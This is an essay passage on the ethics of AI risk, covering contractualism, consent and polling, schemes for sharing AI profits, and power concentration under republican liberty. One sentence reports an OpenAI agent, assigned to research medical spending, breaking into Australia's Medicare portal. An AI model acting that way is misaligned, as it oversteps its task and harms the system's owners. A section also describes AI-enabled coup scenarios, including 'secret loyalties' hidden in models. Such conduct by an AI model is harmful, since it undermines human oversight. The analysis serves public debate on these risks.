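In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) applies this reasoning to AI. Curran imagines a philanthropist who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe kills all 100 million inhabitants of a country. It would save 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment. But it would improve each inhabitant's chance of survival by only one in two million, so a contractualist who refuses to add up different people's complaints must treat the ten patients.

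Some philosophers allow smaller complaints to add up if each is serious enough to be relevant beside the larger one. Curran tests relevance by asking what sacrifice morality would require. If Harry sees a child choking across a road, he ought to cross, even at a tiny risk of being killed by a car. Tiny risks of death are therefore irrelevant beside near-certain death. A 15 per cent risk seems different, since few people would say that Harry must cross at those odds. Curran's argument is about whom to help rather than whom one may endanger, but a complaint against a danger somebody else creates should count for at least as much.

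*Ex post* contractualists consider the complaint of whoever ends up suffering the harm, even if nobody yet knows who that will be. In one of Steuwer's cases, a government can avert a disaster in two ways. In the first, a man in Florida loses his leg. In the second, the government spins a roulette wheel that is certain to kill exactly one of 40 million Californians. On the *ex ante* view, each Californian has only a tiny complaint, so the government may spin the wheel, and Steuwer accepts this result. On the *ex post* view, the complaint of the Californian who will die counts in full.

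*Ex post* contractualists discount complaints unless it is certain that somebody will be harmed, though they are often said not to discount them at all. If each Californian faced a separate one-in-40-million chance of death, there would be a 37 per cent chance that nobody died, and the *ex post* principle that Steuwer formulates would discount the strongest complaint by that amount. Without any discount, the theory becomes unworkable. Curran imagines a new flight path over an island with one inhabitant, which would save many travellers a lot of time but carry a minute risk of a plane falling on the islander. An undiscounted complaint of death would rule out the flight path, however small the risk.

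The *ex ante* and *ex post* approaches give nearly the same result for human extinction, because if an AI system kills either everyone or no one, the chance that somebody dies equals each person's own chance of dying. The approaches differ more over smaller harms. Suppose a medical AI system is virtually certain to miss one fatal illness among ten million patients. Each patient has only a weak complaint *ex ante*, but one of them has a complaint of almost full strength *ex post*.

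Contractualism may give too little weight to small chances of vast disasters. Curran describes a volcano with a 0.05 per cent chance of killing a city of ten million people. If a government can either remove that danger or cure one dying man, contractualism seems to favour curing the man, although the volcano's expected toll is 5,000 deaths. Curran admits that this is hard to accept and suggests judging programmes of disaster prevention as a whole, since a large enough programme will almost certainly save somebody. A contractualist would similarly have only a weak objection to a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from a single AI model, but should judge the whole series if the risk accumulates over many models. This difficulty with small risks does not weaken the complaint against a 15 per cent risk.

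Companies can apply the contractualist test when the harm is limited. In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) tried it on Dora, an AI system that phones patients at 12 British hospital trusts for routine checks, such as after cataract surgery. They listed the benefits, risks and limits on autonomy for patients, clinicians, hospitals and the developer, and asked whether any group could reasonably object to the distribution. They found an unexpected risk to clinicians' autonomy.

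It worked partly because the affected groups were easy to list and Dora can pass worrying cases to a human. But only the paper's own authors took part in the four workshops, and some of them worked for Dora's developer. They judged what patients could reasonably reject before any patient had taken part. Hypothetical consent has this weakness in general, because somebody has to decide which objections are reasonable, and for AI that person may work for the developer. Hansson adds that people follow different rules for handling uncertainty, so even reasonable people may never agree on one principle about risk.

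### The taxi driver's question

Häggström uses a taxi ride to examine actual consent. You are in the back seat with the two people closest to you when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes, but there is a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so you decline.

Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5 in August 2025. Nobody could reliably estimate the risk from GPT-5, eight billion lives were at stake instead of four, and Altman, unlike the driver, had not asked permission. Häggström thinks each of these differences gives Altman a stronger obligation to hold back. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month without a catastrophe, which suggests at most that this particular risk was small.

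The comparison is a little unfair, because the jump is a terrible bet whether or not anyone consents. For a passenger with 40 years to live, a 1 per cent chance of death takes away nearly five months of life on average, and the jump saves only five minutes. Suppose one passenger is having a heart attack, and arriving five minutes sooner would raise her chance of survival by ten percentage points. The jump would then save 0.1 lives in expectation and lose about 0.04. She begs the driver to go, and the other two passengers refuse. This version is closer to the dispute over AI, in which a dying patient and a healthy farmer have opposite interests. It also separates the question of consent from the expected number of lives saved, because two people can still object to a gamble that saves lives on average.

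Häggström knows of one earlier case in which a project's leaders risked everyone's lives. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, Manhattan Project physicists investigated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but the report on the question ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and because the project was secret, nobody outside it could object.

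In medicine, a doctor needs each patient's informed consent. If this rule applied to large engineering projects, every person on Earth would have a veto, and Häggström accepts that technological progress would then stop. Hansson makes the same point about smaller risks. If anyone could stop other people from driving or heating their houses with coal, the result would be a society of stalemates. Häggström therefore asks for the weaker "democratically legitimate collective consent" of the population. This would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and an electorate that understood the subject, and in August 2025 he thought that none of this existed.

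An election lets a majority accept a risk on behalf of a minority. Majorities do this whenever they approve an airport or a dam, and public life would be impossible if they couldn't. But the people who lose such a vote can usually go to court, claim compensation and try to win the next election, and none of this would be possible after extinction. There is also no electorate that includes everyone at risk. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would leave out 96 per cent of the people at risk. A majority vote alone shows only that the losers are outnumbered. The majority can more plausibly speak for them if they also get fair terms from the project, as Hansson's criterion requires.

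Using a company's AI products isn't consent to the risks of its future models, though the company might argue that it is. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe accepts, at most, the risk of a bad recipe. Giving up the chatbot wouldn't protect them from a future model, so using it can't express a choice about that danger. Widespread use doesn't imply approval either. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51 per cent of Americans had used AI to research topics they were curious about, but the same poll found low trust in AI and more concern than excitement. Gallup (2026) found that only 27 per cent trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, and that young adults had become more negative about AI despite adopting it.

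Silence is even weaker evidence of consent. It can count as agreement when people know about a proposal, can easily object and have reason to think an objection would matter. A club member who ignores a notice about a higher membership fee meets these conditions, but most people don't meet the first one for AI because they have never been notified of the risk of extinction.

### The Statement on Superintelligence and the polls

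Since October 2025 there has been some evidence of how people would answer if asked for their consent. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that a group of scientists and public figures issued the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October. The statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

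*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, denies that it is a ban in the usual sense and describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complains that no AI developer has been "asking humanity if this is OK". The statement's demand for public buy-in amounts to asking for something like collective consent, but the statement doesn't specify which public must agree or how large a majority is needed.

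Aguirre adds that the institute did ask people, but the 2,000 it surveyed were all Americans. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports the results. The headline figure of 64 per cent combines two views, which Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* separates. Thirty per cent thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34 per cent would allow it once it was shown to be safe and controllable. The table compares this survey with later ones from the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

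| Survey | Who answered | Subject | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Superhuman AI | 64% never, or not until proven safe and controllable |
| The same survey | The same adults | Expert-level AI | 17% never; 40% halt until proven safe and controllable |
| Pew Research Center, 17 to 23 February 2026 | US adults | Speed of AI's advance | 63% too quick; 19% about right; 2% too slow; 16% not sure |
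| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% standards; 8% no regulation |
| The same survey | The same voters | Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% standards; 21% ban |

Expert-level AI roughly corresponds to highly capable AI, and 57 per cent of respondents opposed developing it under the conditions of the time. Only 5 per cent wanted either kind of AI as quickly as possible. But the institute campaigns for the prohibition, and it described the technology to respondents and asked them about its benefits and risks. Most people had probably not thought much about superhuman AI beforehand, so the descriptions may have influenced their answers. Pew asked a simpler question and has no campaign to promote, so its 63 per cent is a more reliable sign of general unease, though it doesn't show what people want done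 about AI.

Poll results depend heavily on the options offered. In an earlier poll for the AI Policy Institute, most respondents wanted the government to prevent superintelligence (PC Gamer, *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*). In June 2026, when voters could choose mandatory safety standards instead of a ban on more powerful systems, only a fifth chose the ban. In September 2026, Common Dreams reported that more than two thirds of voters supported a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence outright and pause AI development until there were guardrails. Many people evidently support a ban when it is described on its own, but prefer regulation when that is also available.

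Polls can undermine a claim that people have already consented, though they can't give consent on anyone's behalf. The American polls consistently undermine that claim, despite their different wordings. They provide much less evidence about the rest of the world, and they don't settle what people would accept in return for a large enough benefit. Decker believes that people would accept some risk of death if everyone alive could have immortality in exchange. None of these polls offered that trade, so Decker may be right about many people. Even so, someone who is confident that others would accept a risk should still ask them if there is time.

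### The people who would die waiting

Decker also argues that extinction would only change when people die, since AGI offers the only plausible way to avoid death. On this view, delaying AI wrongs the people it would have saved. The claim is exaggerated, because dying at 30 is much worse for most people than dying at 80. But a more modest version is hard to dismiss. If a safe launch would cure a woman who will otherwise die next year, she has a serious complaint against waiting five years.

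Her complaint is also a problem for contractualists. Suppose she will certainly die without the launch and has an 85 per cent chance of a long life with it. A healthy person of the same age who would gain nothing from AI faces a 15 per cent chance of losing a similar life. If complaints depend only on how much each person stands to gain or lose, hers is stronger. Contractualists don't add complaints together, so the far greater number of healthy people makes no difference. Contractualism therefore appears to require the launch for her sake, even though it seemed to protect individuals from the gamble.

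The usual reply is that doing harm is worse than allowing it. A surgeon may not kill one healthy patient for organs that would save five others, even though five deaths are worse than one. Steigleder puts duties not to harm people first and recognises duties to help them under certain conditions, but denies that anyone may sacrifice one person for another, or even for many others. A company whose system kills people has harmed them, while a company that waits has failed to save people from a disease it didn't cause. The dying woman therefore has a claim to help, but the healthy have a stronger claim not to be endangered for her sake.

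Consequentialists reject this distinction, since the woman dies either way. It is also harder to apply to governments than to companies. A company that waits is withholding help, but a government that forbids a willing company to proceed is stopping a rescue, like someone who blocks an ambulance. Blocking an ambulance usually counts as doing harm, but a police officer may stop one from speeding through a crowd, because the patient has no right to a rescue that endangers the pedestrians. The comparison supports a ban only if the danger is real and there is no safer way to proceed.

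The distinction can also be used to excuse governments that do nothing, since they would only be allowing companies to endanger people. Human rights law gives this excuse some support. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the right to life to AI and notes that the right's prohibition on killing binds only agents of the state, so it doesn't directly apply to private companies. But the paper concludes that states have an international obligation to regulate AI. A state's duty to protect people requires it to prevent harm by others, so a government can violate that duty by doing nothing.

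There is still a duty to help the woman. Anyone who asks her to wait should be able to explain what the delay will achieve and what else they will do for her, such as paying for narrower AI tools that could speed up the search for a drug. A five-year delay that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 6 to 2 per cent is much easier to justify to her than one during which nobody does any safety research.

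### The 100 people, group by group

Hansson's criterion applies to each group separately, so the total is irrelevant. The table shows both invented projects' expected scores at a 15 per cent risk of death. The first project gives most of the gains to the owners, and the second does much more for the worst-off.

| Group | Number of people | Nobody builds | First project | Second project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
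| Owners and staff | 10 | 80 | 170 | 80.75 |
| The middle | 60 | 50 | 51 | 51 |
| The worst-off | 30 | 20 | 12.75 | 42.5 |

The first project fails because it worsens the prospects of the 30 worst-off people. The middle group passes the test of advantage by one point, but its members bear the same risk of death as the owners, who gain 90 points each. The middle group therefore resembles Hansson's lower class, for whom the system is only marginally worthwhile, and its members could reasonably object that their share is unfair.

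If everyone voted according to their own expected score, the first project would still win by 70 votes to 30. That majority depends on the middle group, which gains only while the risk stays below 16.7 per cent. At a risk of 17 per cent, the project would lose by 90 votes to 10. Nobody can estimate the risk from highly capable AI to within two percentage points, so voters could easily approve a project that most of them would reject if they knew the true figure.

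Simple *ex ante* contractualism gives the even stranger result that the owners have the strongest complaint. Each owner would lose 90 expected points if nobody built the system, while each of the worst-off would lose only 7.25 if somebody did. Even if we take square roots to give extra weight to the badly off, an owner's complaint is still more than four times as strong as that of someone among the worst-off. To avoid this result, a contractualist has to hold that missing out on a fortune is a weaker ground for complaint than having someone else endanger your life, which again relies on the distinction between doing and allowing harm.

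The second project improves every group's prospects at the same 15 per cent risk, although the owners gain less than a point. It therefore meets Hansson's condition of advantage, and its shares are much easier to defend. But a better expected score isn't consent, and we can find out whether people accept the gamble only by asking them. One of the worst-off might well prefer a secure life at 20 to a gamble that offers 50 or death.

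## Checking whether sharing the gains would repair the unfairness

If the first invented project succeeds, the 30 worst-off people lose a total of 150 points, and the ten owners could compensate them with an eighth of the 1,200 points they gain. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed that a change counts as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do so. This outcome passes that test.

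The usual defence of this test is sensible for railways but fits highly capable AI less well. The defence is that a society carries out thousands of projects, so someone who loses from a new railway will probably gain from a new drug, and a government that wants a fairer distribution can change its taxes instead of delaying each project until every loser is compensated. But AI may take a call-centre worker's job and every similar job she might move to, and the winners may be taxed by another country's government.

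Being able to compensate people also doesn't answer a complaint of injustice. If a driver knocks down your garden wall and leaves, it's no defence that he could easily afford the repair. Enormous gains from AI likewise show only that the winners could pay. Whether each exposed person ends up better off, which is Hansson's criterion, also depends on what people actually receive. Even a real payment doesn't amount to consent, since sending you a cheque first wouldn't give the driver the right to knock down your wall.

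### Promises to give away a windfall

*The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI firms commit in advance to donating a significant part of any profits so large that a firm could not earn them without a breakthrough that transforms the economy. The money should benefit humanity broadly, and especially reduce the harm done by the AI that generated it. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats the clause as a middle way, partly because taxes may not capture enough of a monopoly's profits.

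The promise is easier to secure early, because a firm that doubts it will ever reach the threshold expects to give up very little by signing. But the threshold also limits what the clause can do. Suppose a clause takes half of a company's yearly profits above $1 trillion. A company that earns $1.2 trillion owes $100 billion, while one that earns $900 billion owes nothing, however many people its products have put out of work. Someone must also have the legal power to enforce the clause. If it is only a company policy, a later board can repeal it when the payments fall due.

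OpenAI once had a rule much like a windfall clause. It capped the returns of investors and employees, and anything above the cap belonged to OpenAI's nonprofit. The company removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. The nonprofit received shares instead, which Taylor (2025) valued at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone*. Taylor also wrote that the nonprofit stays in control and will get more shares if the company reaches a certain valuation.

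Whether this weakened the commitment depends on how successful AI turns out to be. Suppose, with invented figures, that investors may receive up to $1 trillion and a charity gets the rest. If the company pays out $500 billion, the charity gets nothing under the limit, but a quarter of the shares would bring it $125 billion. If the company pays out $10 trillion, the charity gets $9 trillion under the limit but only $2.5 trillion from the shares. The charity therefore gains from swapping the limit for shares if AI is a moderately good business, but loses most of the money if AI transforms the economy, which is when sharing would matter most. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, also doubts that OpenAI will honour the promise of further shares. "Theft" is a strong word for a deal that left the nonprofit with $130 billion, but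 the complaint is fair if AI produces the very large profits for which OpenAI designed the limit.

### Public ownership of shares

A public fund could hold shares in AI companies and pay the income to citizens, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does with oil money. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious version in June 2026, a bill that would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. His office estimates that a yearly dividend of 5 per cent would give every American more than $1,000 (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Roll Call reports that the plan is also meant to fund housing and other public needs (*Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

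The companies would owe the tax by law, so the scheme wouldn't depend on their goodwill. But they or their shareholders may challenge its constitutionality, as the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) points out. The bill will also lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

A $1,000 dividend would share the gains more than it would compensate people for their losses. A translator in Ohio who has lost $10,000 a year would recover a tenth of that, and a shareholder who has lost nothing would receive the same $1,000. The amount is also uncertain. Growing AI companies may pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the money. Sanders's office promises that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any fall in their value, but a smaller fund would still pay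 smaller dividends.

*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, floated a milder plan in which each leading AI company would give 5 per cent of its equity to American public funds. Even if this covered all the companies in the Sanders bill, it would bring each American only about $100 a year at the same rate of payment. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had held no talks about such a stake.

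President Trump has also discussed voluntary stakes but had published no details by July. A stake wouldn't necessarily benefit the people AI harms. Fortune (2026) reports that income from the government's current shareholdings returns to the government without a designated use, and that no existing rule would direct income from AI shares to people who lose work or pay. Without such a rule, the government would only be one more party that could compensate them.

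Public ownership could also make the risk harder to control. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 per cent of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion. A stake that size would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow, and a regulator deciding whether to delay a dangerous model would then work for one of the developer's shareholders. The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, objects that state ownership would protect incumbents and reduce innovation. In November, Wu's *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (2026) said that Washington had decided it wanted a stake in AI, but the plans still ranged from a compulsory half share to a small voluntary one.

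### Taxes and sharing across borders

A tax on AI profits has advantages over a windfall clause, since a legislature can raise the rate and tax authorities can collect the money every year. But a company that is still losing money owes nothing, even if its products have already put people out of work. A tax on the automated labour itself could start earlier, but somebody would have to define automated labour and distinguish it from ordinary software.

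In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed considering taxes on automated labour and a shift from payroll taxes towards taxes on capital gains and corporate income (The Next Web, 2026). The shift makes sense if labour's share of income keeps falling, because American payroll taxes fund Social Security. The document also suggests a public wealth fund to which AI companies would contribute. But it calls these ideas "early and exploratory", and a passage quoted by Futurism leaves policymakers and companies to work out how to finance the fund. OpenAI has therefore not committed itself to any sum or date. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* is similarly cautious, and recommends using pilots to study taxes on capital, windfall mechanisms and public funds.

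Most of these plans would pay only the citizens of the country that adopts them. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She shares the risk from superintelligence, so fairness requires that she also share the benefits. A windfall clause could include her, but the Sanders dividend would not.

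Governments could share tax revenue across borders, but the countries where the AI companies are based have little reason to agree. More than 130 countries accepted a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent in 2021, and in January 2026 they exempted American multinationals from its main cross-border rules. The United States would have to concede far more in an agreement to send part of the revenue abroad.

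Sharing access is easier, because a company can offer poor countries free or cheap use of a model it has already built, much as Google DeepMind lets any biologist look up AlphaFold's predictions. This could greatly help a clinic without a doctor, but it would be less useful in a village without reliable electricity, and the company can usually withdraw the offer. Free access to a chatbot also does little to make up for the lost wages of a clerk it replaced.

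### Whether generosity would be cheap

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argue, more hopefully, that superintelligence could create so much wealth that even slightly generous people would share enough of it. Giving everybody on Earth $40,000 a year would cost about $300 trillion a year at the 2018 population, nearly four times world output in 2017. To cover that with 5 per cent of its output, the world economy would have to grow 50- to 75-fold, or double about six times. A sufficiently rich state could give everyone an excellent life for 0.1 per cent of its output. It would then matter little whether the state gave 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent, as long as it gave something. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

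The arithmetic is right, but six doublings could take a long time. World output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take more than two centuries. At the 10 per cent growth that Jones assumed, they would take about 44 years. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Bostrom and colleagues cite, thinks that human-level AI could double the economy every year or even every month. Unless growth comes closer to Hanson's figures, many of the people who lose work in the 2020s will be old or dead before sharing the gains costs this little.

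The low cost of sharing gives owners less reason to refuse, but it doesn't give them a reason to share. At present, owners pay wages and taxes partly because they need workers, customers and soldiers, who can strike, shop elsewhere or disobey orders. If machines do nearly all the work, a strike will do the owners little harm. Bostrom and colleagues themselves warn that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without public support and take more of the country's output. Its rulers could then refuse to share with few consequences for themselves.

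Some people would give anyway. By the paper's figures, the ten richest Americans already donate at about twice the 5 per cent rate. If several people or states become extremely rich, one generous giver among them might be enough. But the argument covers only causes where cost is the only objection anyone powerful has. A ruler may also object to sending money to people who want to remove him, because they could use it to do so. Rival states, however rich, may feel they have nothing to spare if they believe every extra data centre adds to their military advantage.

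Bostrom and colleagues also suggest a reason to commit early to sharing the gains. While nobody knows who will build superintelligence, nearly everyone benefits from an insurance-like scheme, because a second fortune adds less to a person's life than the first. That reason weakens as the likely winners become easier to identify. The commitment should therefore become binding before the gains arrive, while the people who would receive the money still have votes that count and labour that others need.

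### The transfer among the 100 people

Suppose that if the first project succeeds, a law takes 30 points from each owner and gives 10 points to each of the worst-off. For simplicity, each point taken from an owner adds one point to somebody else. The project still has a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone.

| Group | Nobody builds | Success, no transfer | Success, with transfer | Expected score with transfer |
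|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners and staff | 80 | 200 | 170 | 144.5 |
| The middle | 50 | 60 | 60 | 51 |
| The worst-off | 20 | 15 | 25 | 21.25 |

Every group now has better prospects than if nobody builds, although the expected total is still 5,142.5. Taking only 15 points from each owner would bring the worst-off back up to 20. That might have looked fair, but it would still be unfair because they would get the 20 only if they survived, making their expected score 17. They need about 23.5 on success to make up for the risk of death as well, which means taking nearly 26 points from each owner.

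The payment must also be reliable. If there is more than about a 15 per cent chance that the owners avoid paying, the worst-off again have poorer prospects than if nobody had built anything.

Even with the transfer, building is worse than not building under the priority view, applied to each outcome with square roots. The transfer raises the expected total of square roots from 614 to about 633, but the total without building is 648. The shortfall comes from the chance that everybody dies, not from inequality after success, since the total if the project succeeds is 745. For someone in the middle group, rising from 50 to 60 adds 0.7 to the square root, while falling from 50 to 0 subtracts 7.1. The gamble therefore lowers that person's expected square root, even though it raises their expected score from 50 to 51.

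So a project can improve everyone's prospects and still be worse by a principle that gives priority to the badly off. To somebody judging *ex ante*, it will seem perverse to forbid a gamble out of concern for 100 people when it improves the prospects of every one of them. If one weights each person's expected score instead, the project scores 687 and easily beats not building. Somebody judging *ex post* can answer that nobody in the middle group will live at 51. They will live at 60 or die, and if they die, everyone else dies with them.

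The two sides agree about the shares but disagree about the danger. A transfer makes success fairer but doesn't reduce the 15 per cent risk. A large enough transfer could outweigh that risk, even on the *ex post* view. If each owner gave up 64 points, the weighted total would reach 648, and the owners would still expect about 116 each, compared with 80 if nobody built. But the project would then pass because survivors were better off, even though it was just as likely to kill people.

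### Harms that no payment reaches

People who have died can't be compensated, and if everyone dies, nobody is left to pay. Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which policymakers would consider having people compensated for exposure to a risk, especially where nobody could fully compensate them after the harm. Those who might die would have to receive the money before the AI is launched.

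If a year of life is worth $250,000, as in Jones's figures for the United States, 40 years are worth $10 million, and a 1 per cent risk of losing them is worth $100,000. Compensating 340 million Americans for that risk would cost $34 trillion, nearly five times the value of the fund that Sanders proposes. Subtracting the benefits people could expect would lower the total, and Bostrom and colleagues warn that charging innovators for the risks they create while ignoring the wider benefits could discourage useful work. Still, a promise to share the gains later would not compensate people if AI killed them first.

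Other burdens would fall on people before these schemes could pay out. The Fulcrum explains that sovereign wealth funds let their investments grow for 5 to 15 years. A graduate who can't find work in 2026 might be in her late thirties before she receives anything, and a late payment won't give her back the career she would have had. Governments could close part of this gap by borrowing, or by expanding unemployment insurance now. Futurism criticises OpenAI for preferring a fund that would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. Tech Policy Press contrasts the fund's vague mechanism with the direct burdens that data centres already place on underserved communities.

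Electricity bills are a partial exception, because companies have offered to pay while the harm is happening. *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs* (Plautz, 2026) reported in February that Anthropic would cover the full cost of the power its data centres use. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, xAI and OpenAI later signed a similar pledge at the White House, but The Decoder's *Tech giants make non-binding White House pledge* notes that it has no legal force. A household whose bill rises therefore couldn't enforce it. If the companies keep their word, though, the data centres' neighbours will receive something closer to real compensation than any wealth fund has yet offered.

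Money also can't replace political standing. Rawls held that no gain in income makes up for the loss of a basic liberty, and a generous dividend would not restore political influence to people whose votes no longer mattered. People who live on the dividend may also come to depend on whoever pays it. The Sanders bill is meant to give the public a say as well as an income, through a seven-member commission that could use the fund's voting shares to block companies' decisions. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. This would give Americans some indirect influence over the companies, but the girl in Azerbaijan would still have no vote and receive no dividend.

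## Judging who would hold power over the system

The scores for the 100 people don't reflect who controls the system. With the transfer, each of the worst-off has 25 points if the project succeeds, whether the ten owners answer to a parliament that everyone elects or have just abolished it. We could subtract points for a loss of freedom, but that would assume, contrary to Rawls, that enough income can make up for it.

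Concentrated power is control by one person or a small group over AI and what it makes possible. Some people object to it because they expect the group to use it badly. Others think it is wrong for anyone to live at someone else's mercy, however kindly that person behaves. A developer's credible promise to behave well greatly eases the first worry, but it doesn't answer the second objection, because people would still depend on the developer to keep its word.

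### The people who can refuse

In March 1920, rebel soldiers occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, and workers, including those on the railways and in power stations, began a general strike. Kapp could not run the country without them, and he fled within a week.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, expects AI to end this dependence on people who can refuse to help. In an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, she pointed out that anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run Amazon needs many willing helpers, which limits what they can attempt. With AI that does the same work, a small group could carry out plans most people would find abhorrent. Wealthy people could also buy labour much faster. A billionaire who wants a million engineers today has to find, persuade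 and coordinate them, but copying an AI system takes only computing power.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), an earlier report by Hadshar with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, describes how this could lead to a seizure of power. A head of state might fill the army with AI systems loyal to him personally and then cancel the next election. The chief executive of an AI company might hide a "secret loyalty" in models that the government later installs in its own offices. Or a few people might have sole access to systems exceptionally good at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

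Hadshar also thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies needs its citizens' taxes less, and may treat them as some oil-rich autocracies treat theirs. People may also come to rely on AI to follow events that move too fast for them, which would let whoever controls the AI influence what they believe. In the America she imagines, elections continue, but parties choose their candidates with biased AI tools from big technology companies. The candidates compete to offer the most generous handouts, while a few oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment.

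Some steps in this argument have much better evidence than others.

| Step | Evidence so far | What remains a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers need many people to cooperate | Failed coups such as Kapp's, although many dictators have found enough helpers | Nothing |
| AI can do those people's work | Long programming jobs and cheap mass surveillance | Replacing most officials, soldiers and manual workers |
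| The AI obeys a small group | Companies already decide which requests their models refuse | Obedience reliable enough for a coup |
| Nobody stops the group in time | Laws often lag behind technology | Parliaments, courts and rivals all failing at once |
| The new regime lasts | None; Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both fell | Rule that nobody can overthrow |

The evidence on surveillance is fairly strong. Lazar (2024) explains in *Automatic Authorities* that watching people used to take a great deal of labour, but face recognition can now turn a network of street cameras into a way to track nearly everyone. A single decision also affects more people than it used to. When courts in many parts of the United States use one company's software to predict reoffending, the company's chief executive can influence thousands of bail decisions, which no individual could do before.

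The evidence on whether AI systems obey their owners is mixed. An OpenAI agent assigned only to research medical spending broke into Australia's Medicare portal. An AI that does things its owner never asked for poses a separate danger, but it is also an unreliable tool for staging a coup.

Hadshar acknowledges that the argument is a prediction of something very different from the past. If AI never advanced beyond its December 2025 level, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, of a kind seen before. AI has advanced considerably since then, but mostly at work done on computers. It can't yet guard a palace or disperse a crowd, so the soldiers in the argument look harder to replace than the clerks.

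An obvious objection is that nearly everyone, including most of today's rich and powerful, would lose from such a regime and so would unite to prevent it. Hadshar replies that events may move too quickly and that war or unemployment may distract people. Rising share prices could also keep many of the rich content, and it may be hard to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent change. These are plausible reasons why resistance might fail, but they fall well short of showing that it probably would.

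The risk that highly capable AI will concentrate power is an objection to building it only if that concentration can't be prevented. But the checks that prevent it, like any commitment to share the gains, need to be binding before people lose their bargaining power.

### The kindly master

A slave with a kind master who never interferes with him can get up when he likes, choose his own work and keep what he earns. He is free if freedom is simply the absence of interference, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty. Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of what philosophers call republican liberty, argues that the slave is not free, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and nobody would hold him to account.

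Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, gives Pettit's definition of domination as the power to interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices that the other person is in a position to make. A sensible slave will try to please his master to avoid interference, much as someone with a short-tempered spouse may praise them constantly to keep the peace. Pettit suggests an "eyeball test" for freedom, which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery.

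Interference is also possible without domination, as when a friend locks up an alcoholic's drinks at the alcoholic's request. A government can tax people without dominating them if they can contest the tax and the government has to respond. So Pettit's remedy for domination is to make power accountable, and an accountable government can still be very strong.

Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think my freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere with me. Suppose my neighbour is strong enough to break down my door but would never do it. His strength doesn't seem to make me any less free. Pettit can reply that the neighbour would go to prison for breaking in, while a slave's master could interfere without punishment. This explains why the neighbour doesn't reduce my freedom, but it doesn't settle the case of a master who is certain never to interfere. People's intuitions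 differ about that case, and it matters most for AI because many researchers hope to build a system whose goals would never lead it to harm us.

### A friendly superintelligence

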